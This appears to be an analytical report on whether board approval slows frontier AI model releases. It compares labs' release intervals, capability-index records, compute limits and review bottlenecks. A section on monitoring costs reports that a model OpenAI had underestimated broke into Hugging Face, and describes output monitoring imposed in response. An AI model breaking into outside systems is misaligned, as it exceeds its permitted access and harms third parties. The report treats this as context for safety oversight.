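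Abandoned models are even harder to count. A lab can drop a model after a poor early test, before it has a public name, and reuse its data and code in the next one. If directors had asked for that, outsiders would see only a longer gap before the lab's next release, which a failed training run or a shortage of chips would also cause.

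## Release records under different governance

Because labs announce only some of their delays, this section compares release dates, which are available for every public model. Since January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have independent directors overseeing safety, have released new flagship models more often than Meta and xAI, where a founder can decide alone. If board approval slowed releases substantially and the labs were otherwise alike, OpenAI and Anthropic would have released less often. However, most of the likely explanations for the difference have nothing to do with boards.

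### What counts as a flagship

The ranking depends heavily on which models one counts. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 models released between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. It did not count xAI. Six of Google's 11 were Flash or Flash-Lite models, the small, cheap versions that Google sells for routine work.

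A stricter count includes only flagships, meaning models better than anything the same lab had released before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this count possible by combining many benchmark scores into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The table below counts a new model if it beat every earlier model from its own lab on the index. Models released together count once. Small versions and re-releases under an old name don't count. Neither do "Pro" editions, which spend more computing on a model the lab already sells, and a new model doesn't have to beat them. The table also excludes models that only vetted customers can ever use, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings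 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Epoch's table of scores ends on 13 August 2026. For later models, the count relies on scores in Epoch's newsletters, on independent rankings, or on the lab's own claim that the model was its most capable so far. The November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, confirms the date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

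| Lab | Flagships in 2025 | Flagships in 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
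| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) |
| Meta | Llama 4 (5 April) | Muse Spark (8 April), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 July), Muse Spark 1.2 (5 August), Muse Wonder (12 October) |
| xAI | Grok 3 (19 February), Grok 4 (9 July) | Grok 4.20 (17 February), Grok 4.5 (8 July), Grok 4.6 (12 August) |

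Some release dates are debatable. Epoch dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, when xAI opened it to developers, but xAI's own customers had been using it since February. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026), so some customers had it in late October.

### Counts, intervals and gaps

| Lab | Flagships | Median interval | Longest gap | New generations only | Without restricted launches |
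|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 56 days | 87 days | 2 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 66 days | 126 days | 3 | 8 |
| Meta | 5 | 80 days | 368 days | 3 | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | 140 days | 223 days | 2 | 5 |
| Google | 5 | 158 days | 232 days | 2 | 3 |

Anthropic released a flagship model about every eight weeks and never went three months without one. Its shortest gap was 12 days, between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If a committee that met monthly had needed to approve each model, it would have had to consider both at one meeting or call an extra one. Anthropic's published rules did not require such approval.

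The last two columns show that the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a release. If only new generations count (a new whole number or a new family name), Anthropic falls from first place to joint last. Meta rises to joint first with OpenAI because it gave its models three different names in two years (Llama 4, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder), while Anthropic mostly added decimals. This count therefore depends as much on how a lab names its models as on how quickly it releases them.

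Excluding restricted launches changes Google's rank the most. Google first opened Argon and Carbon to selected customers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. Without those three models, Google drops from a tie for third place to last. GPT-5.6 could also count as restricted because the US government had asked for a staggered launch. Excluding it would remove one more OpenAI model, but OpenAI would still be second.

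Small models matter even more for Google. Two of its Flash models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in January 2025 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, each beat everything Google had released before it. If they count as flagships, Google has seven and its median interval falls from 158 days to 81, about the same as Meta's.

The rule leaves out two prominent OpenAI launches. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored five points below the older o1. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 0.4 points below GPT-5, well within the margin of error. If GPT-5.1 counted, OpenAI's median interval would be 56 days, the same as Anthropic's.

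Epoch's table omits Grok 4.7, which was on the market by early November 2026. Counting it would give xAI six flagships and leave its median gap at 140 days. The table also omits Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025. Including that model would shorten the longest gap from 223 days to about 140.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with independent directors, rank first and second in release frequency whenever minor versions count as releases. No reasonable way of counting releases makes Meta and xAI both faster than these two labs. Even if only new generations count, xAI ties with Anthropic.

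### Which labs set the records

A lab can release often if each model is only slightly better than the last, so capability matters as well as frequency. Epoch marks the models that scored higher than any earlier model from any lab. The table below extends this list to early December 2026. "Behind the record" is the gap in ECI points between a lab's best model and the world's best model at the time.

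| Lab | Behind the record, end of 2024 | Behind the record, 13 August 2026 | Points gained in between | Records since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 | 19.0 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 8.4 | 0 | 28.2 | 3 |
| Google | 7.5 | 5.4 | 22.0 | 2 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 6.3 | 25.4 | 0 |
| Meta | 13.7 | 7.3 | 26.2 | 0 |

OpenAI's nine records include four "Pro" editions that do not count as flagships, plus o3-pro. Google's two records were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. ProPakistani (2026) relays that no Anthropic model had topped the index since June 2024.

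The lead changed hands several times in the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On those figures, Fable 5.1 held the record for two days, from its release on 1 September until OpenAI released Astra. By late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra shared the top spot with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Google's Argon had just missed it, with 166 points. (Epoch revises scores as it adds results, which is why Astra could be ahead of a model on 166.)

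Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it eight days later, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. The two models still led the index when Hong (2026) tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Neither Meta nor xAI has held the record. xAI nearly did in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 146.9 against 147.5 for o3-pro, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 129.0 in July 2024, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but between January 2025 and August 2026 Meta's flagships trailed the record by about six points or more. Muse Wonder did better on another index. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Wonder Full, the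 larger version, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58.

The founder-controlled labs look better when measured by points gained. Between the end of 2024 and August 2026, Meta and xAI each gained more than OpenAI or Google and roughly halved their distance from the record. Improvement is arguably the better measure of speed, but both labs started well behind, and a lab that is behind can copy techniques that the leaders had to discover. Anthropic, where a trust can appoint most of the directors, gained the most, and it started closer to the record than Meta or xAI did.

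A high score does not mean customers find a model useful. None of the six models in Hong's test met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *AI #197*, Zvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Opus 5.5 for most work.

### Meta's year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and its next flagship, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The 368-day gap is the longest in the comparison. Throughout that time, Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes, and no board committee reviewed releases yet. This suggests that founder control alone is not enough to make a lab release models quickly.

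Llama 4 was a fairly weak starting point. Its best released version, Maverick, scored 133.0, slightly below a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released the previous December and 11.6 points below the record. Epoch estimates that the leading models improve by 14 points a year, which put Meta about ten months behind. Meta then spent months trying to improve the postponed Behemoth model.

*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (October 2026) dates the start of Meta's AI overhaul to fourteen months earlier, or about August 2025. According to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, Zuckerberg pledged billions of dollars and aggressively recruited researchers from rivals. Muse Spark came out about eight months after the overhaul began. It scored 152.6, which was 6 points below the record, or about five months behind. Meta therefore gained on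 the leaders during the year in which it released nothing.

The overhaul is probably the best argument for founder control in Meta's record. Zuckerberg could abandon a product line, spend heavily and hire expensive people without persuading sceptical directors, and a board that controlled him might have taken months to agree. Any time saved came from his control over budgets and strategy, which a requirement for board approval of finished models would not have affected.

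After Muse Spark, Meta released flagships at intervals of 92, 27 and 68 days. The median of 68 days is slightly longer than OpenAI's 66 and longer than Anthropic's 56. These releases offer a limited test of whether founder control helps only once a model is ready, as a defender of the sign-off view could argue. There are only three intervals, and at least one Muse model was late for safety reasons, by Zuckerberg's account.

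The gap does not rule out that a board gate would have slowed Meta further, perhaps to 380 days. But a 12-day approval would have added about 3% to the year, and it could have held up the release only in the final weeks.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the model of the same name on 12 October. It was Meta's first flagship after Zuckerberg announced the directors' review. Meta says it released the model in line with its scaling framework and promised a full safety report "soon", but it did not mention the directors. If the directors checked the release against the criteria, they did so before the report was public. The model came out 68 days after the previous flagship, a gap well within Meta's usual range.

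### OpenAI before and after its board gained power

Comparing OpenAI's releases over time removes some of the differences between companies. The comparison is split at mid-September 2024, when the SSC became independent, and at late October 2025, when the attorneys general's conditions confirmed that the committee could halt releases. The table starts with the first flagship after GPT-4.

| Period | Directors' position | New flagships | Median interval | Average gain per flagship |
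|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to mid-September 2024 | Full board, then a committee that included Altman | 3 | 122 days | 3.5 points |
| Mid-September 2024 to late October 2025 | Independent SSC | 3 | 113 days | 4.5 points |
| Late October 2025 to early December 2026 | SSC with a confirmed power to halt releases | 7 | 56 days | 3.4 points |

OpenAI released models faster as its directors gained power. At face value, this contradicts the view that board sign-off slows releases. But the table would look much the same if the directors had slowed releases a little while something else sped them up a lot.

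Reasoning models may explain the first change. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, four days before it announced the independent committee. Epoch estimates that the record rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. Because the two events were so close together, OpenAI's release dates are not enough to separate the effect of the committee from that of the new technique.

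Around October 2025, OpenAI began releasing smaller improvements more often, and the five flagships from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 2.2 points each. The whole industry was also accelerating. Anthropic's median interval between releases was 75 days up to the end of October 2025 and 52 days afterwards, although nobody had imposed new conditions on its board.

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at a comparable company. OpenAI's median fell by 57 days and Anthropic's by 23, so the estimated effect of the new conditions is to speed OpenAI up by 34 days. A new right to halt releases seems unlikely to have done that. The result mostly shows how much other changes, such as the switch to frequent small updates, can distort a comparison based on a handful of releases.

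OpenAI's stricter safety rules since the summer of 2026 are also barely visible in its release dates. Even with GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was 75 days, two days shorter than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year. The dates alone give no reason to suspect a cancelled flagship. If GPT-6.1 had come out in mid-October, there would have been two gaps of about five weeks instead.

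### Why the dates cannot isolate governance

Five labs are too few for this kind of comparison. Even if Meta and xAI had been the two slowest on every measure, there would have been a one-in-ten chance of that happening by luck, because there are ten ways to pick two labs out of five. Researchers usually look for a chance of one in twenty or less. Meta and xAI were not the two slowest on every measure, since Google has the longest median interval.

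Google is also hard to classify. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is chief executive and neither can win a vote without the other. Google's framework leaves release decisions to an internal management body. If Google counts as founder-controlled because of the votes, the two groups separate completely, with five flagships at each of the three founder-controlled labs and nine and twelve at the two board-checked labs. If it counts as an ordinary company run by a hired executive, that separation disappears, so the pattern is weak evidence.

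The labs differ in many other ways that affect release speed, including funding, computing power and number of researchers. Google and Meta pay for AI out of large advertising businesses. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to FORSMILE, and another $26 billion from seven technology companies. Causation could also run from speed to governance, since a lab with a strong lead may find it easier to accept independent oversight, while a lab that has fallen behind may give its founder more freedom to catch up.

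Release intervals also don't reveal a delay that is the same for every model, such as the 20-day wait in the earlier example. Outsiders can sometimes see the lag directly. Epoch AI lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented it, and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI kept working on the model during that time, so only part of the gap could have been waiting. Such cases are rare because labs seldom show a model before they are ready to sell it.

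The intervals also vary too much to reveal a short delay that did lengthen them. OpenAI's seven most recent ones average 67 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 31 days. Suppose a new board gate made every interval $\Delta$ days longer, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ stayed the same. To tell the difference from chance with the usual confidence, an observer would need roughly this many releases both before and after the change:

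$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a 5-day delay would take about 300 releases on each side of the rule change. At six or seven flagships a year, OpenAI would need more than 40 years to produce that many under the new rules. Detecting a 30-day delay would take about nine releases on each side, or a little over a year, so a gate that added a month to every interval between releases should be visible fairly soon.

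The release history counts against a strong version of the sign-off view, in which a lab can keep up only if its founder is free to act without board constraints. The two labs that released flagships most often also set 12 of the 14 records since January 2025, and both had directors with some independent power over their executives. The release dates don't rule out a delay of a few days per model. They also can't show how much a mandatory board vote would slow releases, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires its directors to approve a model before release.

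## Compute, data and engineering as limits on release speed

Labs differ in many ways besides their boards, so comparing release dates can't isolate a board's effect. Another way to test whether board sign-off slows releases is to estimate how long the other steps take, since a lab has to train, test and serve a model whoever approves it. Outsiders have reasonable estimates of training times and spending, but labs publish very little about how long post-training and testing take.

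### How long a training run lasts

Epoch AI gathered training times for 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. The typical training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

It probably can't keep growing for long, because a lab that starts a very long run commits itself to today's methods and chips while both keep improving. A lab that starts later has better ones but less time before its target date. Suppose the lab needs the model on date $D$, starts training on date $s$, and methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate $g$ per year. In the simplest model, the effective compute it gets is

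$$E = (D - s)\,e^{g s}$$

The best length for a training run is $1/g$ years, where $g$ is the continuous annual growth rate of effective computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. This gives $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$ and a best length of about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is the same, with a range of 6 to 14 months. On its trend, labs reach this length around May 2027, although the date could fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029.

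Faster research would shorten the optimal training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs to tenfold a year for the whole process. At tenfold a year, the formula gives an optimal run of 4.6 months.

Even that is longer than the gap between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about two months. Labs can overlap their runs or build several releases on one pretrained model, as OpenAI plans to do with the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Most flagships are therefore probably updates that need no new pretraining run. Pretraining limits how quickly a lab can release a new generation, but the timing of an update depends on post-training and testing. Those steps are much shorter, so a wait for approval of the same length is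 a larger share of the total time.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute

Each whole-number generation of GPT used to take roughly 100 times more training compute than the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mostly to time constraints.

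Until late 2024, labs typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

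OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Either would have needed many more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and more high-quality training tasks, which take time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were better than its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as much as its data, experiments and schedule allowed.

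If that is right, the inputs view explains GPT-5 well. On this view, competition set the date, and the supply of experiments and data determined which model OpenAI could finish by then. But this is an inference from outside the company, and it explains the model's size better than its exact launch date. It is also compatible with a week's wait for approval in July 2025.

Although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI estimates that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. It also estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

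### How labs divide their chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and to training that did not feed directly into a released model. Epoch AI also concludes from media reports that OpenAI used more compute that year for experiments than for final training runs or for serving customers.

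Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar spending when they prepared to list their shares. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at both. In theory, a company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

This split limits what a sign-off wait can waste. If a finished model sits idle for a week, experiments for its successors can continue, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026. The split also supports the inputs view, because when experiments use most of the chips, the number of ideas a lab can test depends directly on how many chips it has.

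Comparing training with serving is harder because companies report costs differently. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's own projections, that the company spent $4.1 billion of its about $9.7 billion in total 2025 expenses on training models. The rest included staff and running models for customers.

A shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, can delay a launch even after everyone has approved it. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it went first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Sam Altman wrote that the company had run out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the following week. Subscribers paying $20 a month began to get the model six days after the release. On 1 April, after a new image generator had overloaded the company's servers, Altman warned users to expect delays to new releases.

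Companies sometimes stagger launches for reasons other than scarce chips. The government asked for the staggered launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited early access to GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Anyone measuring the time between the first and last customers' access would need to know why each launch was staggered before attributing the delay to chip shortages or approval.

### Chips, memory and power

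OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than the supply of AI chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as it spent on everything in 2025. Price changes make spending an inexact measure of computing power, but Epoch AI also says that demand for chips still exceeds supply.

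The gap also limits how fast training can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. The chip supply is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so labs can keep up that pace only by giving single runs a larger share of the world's chips or by running them for longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and the nine-month limit would end that contribution.

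Memory matters most when a lab serves a model. The chips have to hold the model's weights and the text it is working on, and pass data to one another quickly. A chip that does arithmetic fast can serve only a few customers if it has too little memory. For this reason, Epoch AI now measures serving capacity with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for arithmetic alone. Serving is therefore becoming easier at a faster rate than chip counts suggest, though agents also use far more computing than a chat does.

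Power and building sites take longest to expand. Cunningham and colleagues relay a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. A data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, so a cancellation now reduces the compute available for models some years away but has almost no effect on the release date of a model already in testing. A shortage of serving chips, by contrast, can delay a launch by days.

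Delays caused by limited compute, data and engineering are separate from the time a board takes to approve a release. A lab with twice the power supply would train a bigger model or run more experiments, and its directors could still take a week to approve the result. Compute largely determines how good the next model can be, but that doesn't show that approval takes no time.

### The lab with the largest data centre

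xAI is a useful test of both views because it has a controlling founder and an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of operating AI data centres put Colossus 2, in Tennessee, first, at about 946 megawatts. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. The site belongs to SpaceX, xAI's owner, and it was still the largest in November.

In August 2026 xAI's best model was roughly five months behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), even though Musk could make decisions alone and the lab had the world's biggest computing site.

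The case has weaknesses. The ranking compares single sites, and a rival with several medium-sized sites may have more compute in total. Outsiders can't tell how much of Colossus 2 trains new models rather than running experiments or serving customers. Chips also take months to affect results, so a site that grew during 2026 may not show its full benefit until 2027. xAI also started in 2023, later than its rivals.

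OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 also suggests that compute needs good methods to go with it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 did score below the older o1 on Epoch AI's index.

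### After the code is written

AI agents now write much of the code in software companies, which should shorten engineering time. Two studies from 2026 found that much of the gain disappears when people check the work and decide whether to ship it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the product. By April 2026 each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Other things at the company had changed too, so the researchers attribute only about a 1.5-fold gain to AI use under their strictest comparison.

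The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is a correlation, because the labels were not random and harder tasks may have gone to AI more often.

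The company dealt with the queue mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of earlier changes rose per developer, but not as a share of all pull requests. The researchers warn that this measure would miss faults that develop more slowly.

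At this company, hundreds of engineers send reviewers thousands of changes a month, while a frontier lab's board committee would see perhaps six models a year. The doubled load is therefore a better guide to what happens to the safety staff who prepare the evidence than to the directors who read it. The study does show how an organisation can keep a formal check with tolerable waiting times and still get less scrutiny from it.

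Evidence from AI developers themselves is thinner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors who apparently run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The code that matters most for a frontier model is private, and labs may check it more carefully than the code they publish.

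Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work all the way to release. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made these gains:

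| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The economists explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means hardly at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

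$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the work AI speeds up and $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling $X$ raises output by 21%. Raising it without limit raises output by only 26%, because people still have to do their part.

If a model release resembles a software release, the study gives some support to the view that sign-off slows releases, because approval is one of the human steps that remain. But the human stages in the study also include testing, fixing and deciding whether a product is worth launching, so the data can't isolate the effect of approval. The economists also note that they don't cover software that companies build for internal use. Some developers may have written more code for projects they never meant to release.

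Anthropic's code output also grew much faster than its release rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The median interval between its flagship releases fell from 75 days to 52, which makes the release rate about 1.4 times as high. The periods don't match exactly and the later models may be bigger improvements, but it is hard to argue that writing code held Anthropic's releases back.

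### Whether researchers can replace chips

The dispute over what limits AI research is about whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If the two are substitutes, a lab with many researchers, or many AI agents doing research, can progress quickly on the chips it has. If they are complements, extra researchers soon run out of compute for their experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether researchers can substitute for compute and did not find an answer. They report that two of their co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of the two inputs, with inconclusive results. Researchers and compute looked like substitutes in Whitfill and Wu's basic model, but like complements when experiments had to grow along with frontier models. Labour can replace a good deal of compute if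 researchers can learn what works from small tests, but not if ideas must be tested near full scale.

A lab could test how much staff and compute limit its progress by giving random teams more staff or more chips, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

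A lab can use AI agents in place of scarce engineers, but the agents need compute, which is also scarce. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The economists also estimated whether AI has begun to speed up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. In their model, this requires each extra point on the ECI to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude while the company's models improved by 16 points, which is $4^{1/16} - 1$, or about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold gain. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point is rising.

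Two researchers writing for the research group METR (2026) consider data, training compute, compute for experiments and compute to run agents as possible bottlenecks, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The bottleneck may shift from one input to another, though people who attribute release speed to inputs often assume that a single one sets the pace. Nobody outside the labs has good enough data to say which one mattered for a given model.

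The answer also determines how much agents can shorten the months before a release, and so what share of the schedule approval might eventually take. Cunningham and colleagues point to a slower effect, in which even minor friction in releasing models reduces revenue and so the money for the next chips. Delaying one model by a few days would barely affect a budget of tens of billions of dollars, but a permanent delay of months might matter.

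### The cost of monitoring

Safety requirements can use compute directly. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a compute overhead of roughly 20%. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring checks all text that a covered model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (RL) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and has applied it since 7 August 2026 whenever Astra uses tools. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model.

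Constantin says monitoring takes a fifth of the machine. But if it adds 20% to the original work, it takes a sixth of the total ($0.2/1.2 \approx 17\%$).

The overhead's effect on training time depends on how OpenAI responds. Suppose RL takes 40 days without the overhead and the lab adds no chips. If the overhead applied to all of the work, training would take 48 days. The real delay would be shorter, because earlier reporting described the overhead as a share of inference compute, and RL also uses compute to update the model. The lab could avoid any delay by moving chips from other work, but it would then run fewer experiments.

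This burden comes from the release bar, because OpenAI's managers imposed the monitoring and it takes effect during training, long before anyone decides on a release. A board would be responsible for it only if directors had demanded monitoring that the managers would otherwise have left out, and nobody has reported that.

### A time budget for one release

No lab has published a full schedule for a frontier model, so the schedule below combines public estimates with assumptions. It covers releases that start with a new pretraining run and releases that update an existing base model.

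| Step | New base model | Update | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 days | none | Midway between a typical three-month run and the seven months or so implied by the growth trend for late 2026 |
| Post-training | 60 days | 40 days | Assumption |
| Final tests and fixes | 30 days | 20 days | Assumption; GPT-4o's formal tests took about a week and GPT-4's took months |
| Total | 240 days | 60 days | |

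The three-month figure is Epoch AI's rough length for the run a company needs to copy a rival's method. The total for an update is close to the median interval between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison is only a loose check because labs can work on several models at once.

A step affects the release date only if it is on the critical path, and the budget treats every step as though it is. The budget also leaves out launch engineering, which can run alongside testing and overlap with part of a wait. The next table therefore gives the largest delay each wait could cause.

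| Sign-off wait | Added to a new base model | Added to an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1% | 3% |
| 7 days | 3% | 12% |
| 15 days (average for a committee that meets every 30 days) | 6% | 25% |
| 30 days | 13% | 50% |

If a delay matters once it adds a tenth to the schedule, a wait for approval would matter at 24 days for a new base model and 6 days for an update. With the 5 days of slack from the earlier example, these thresholds rise to 29 and 11 days. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but other delays are of a similar size. The chip shortage delayed GPT-4.5 by six days for subscribers on cheaper plans, and the monitoring could add up to 8 days to an update. A pretraining run that overran by a tenth would take 15 extra days, which is also the average wait for a monthly committee.

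An on-call committee that decides in two days would cause a delay well below either threshold, while one that meets monthly would seriously delay updates, which are most of what labs now release. The threshold for updates is also likely to fall. If agents halved post-training to 20 days and testing still took 20, an update would take 40 days, and a 4-day wait would add a tenth.

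## Where a delay of days or weeks changes a race

Lengthening a release schedule by a tenth matters little to a lab a year ahead of its rivals but a lot to one a week ahead. How much a board gate matters therefore depends on how long leads last and on what work the lab has to stop while the directors decide.

### How long a lead lasts

According to Epoch AI, models that reach the top of its capabilities index stay there for a median of about seven weeks. Labs set 14 records on the index between January 2025 and mid-August 2026, or one every six weeks. Many of those were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models, so a lab usually keeps the lead for longer than any one of its models does.

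How long a lead lasts also varies a lot. Anthropic held the record for about 12 weeks after it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5.1 then topped the index for two days, and Fable 5.2 was the sole leader for eight days.

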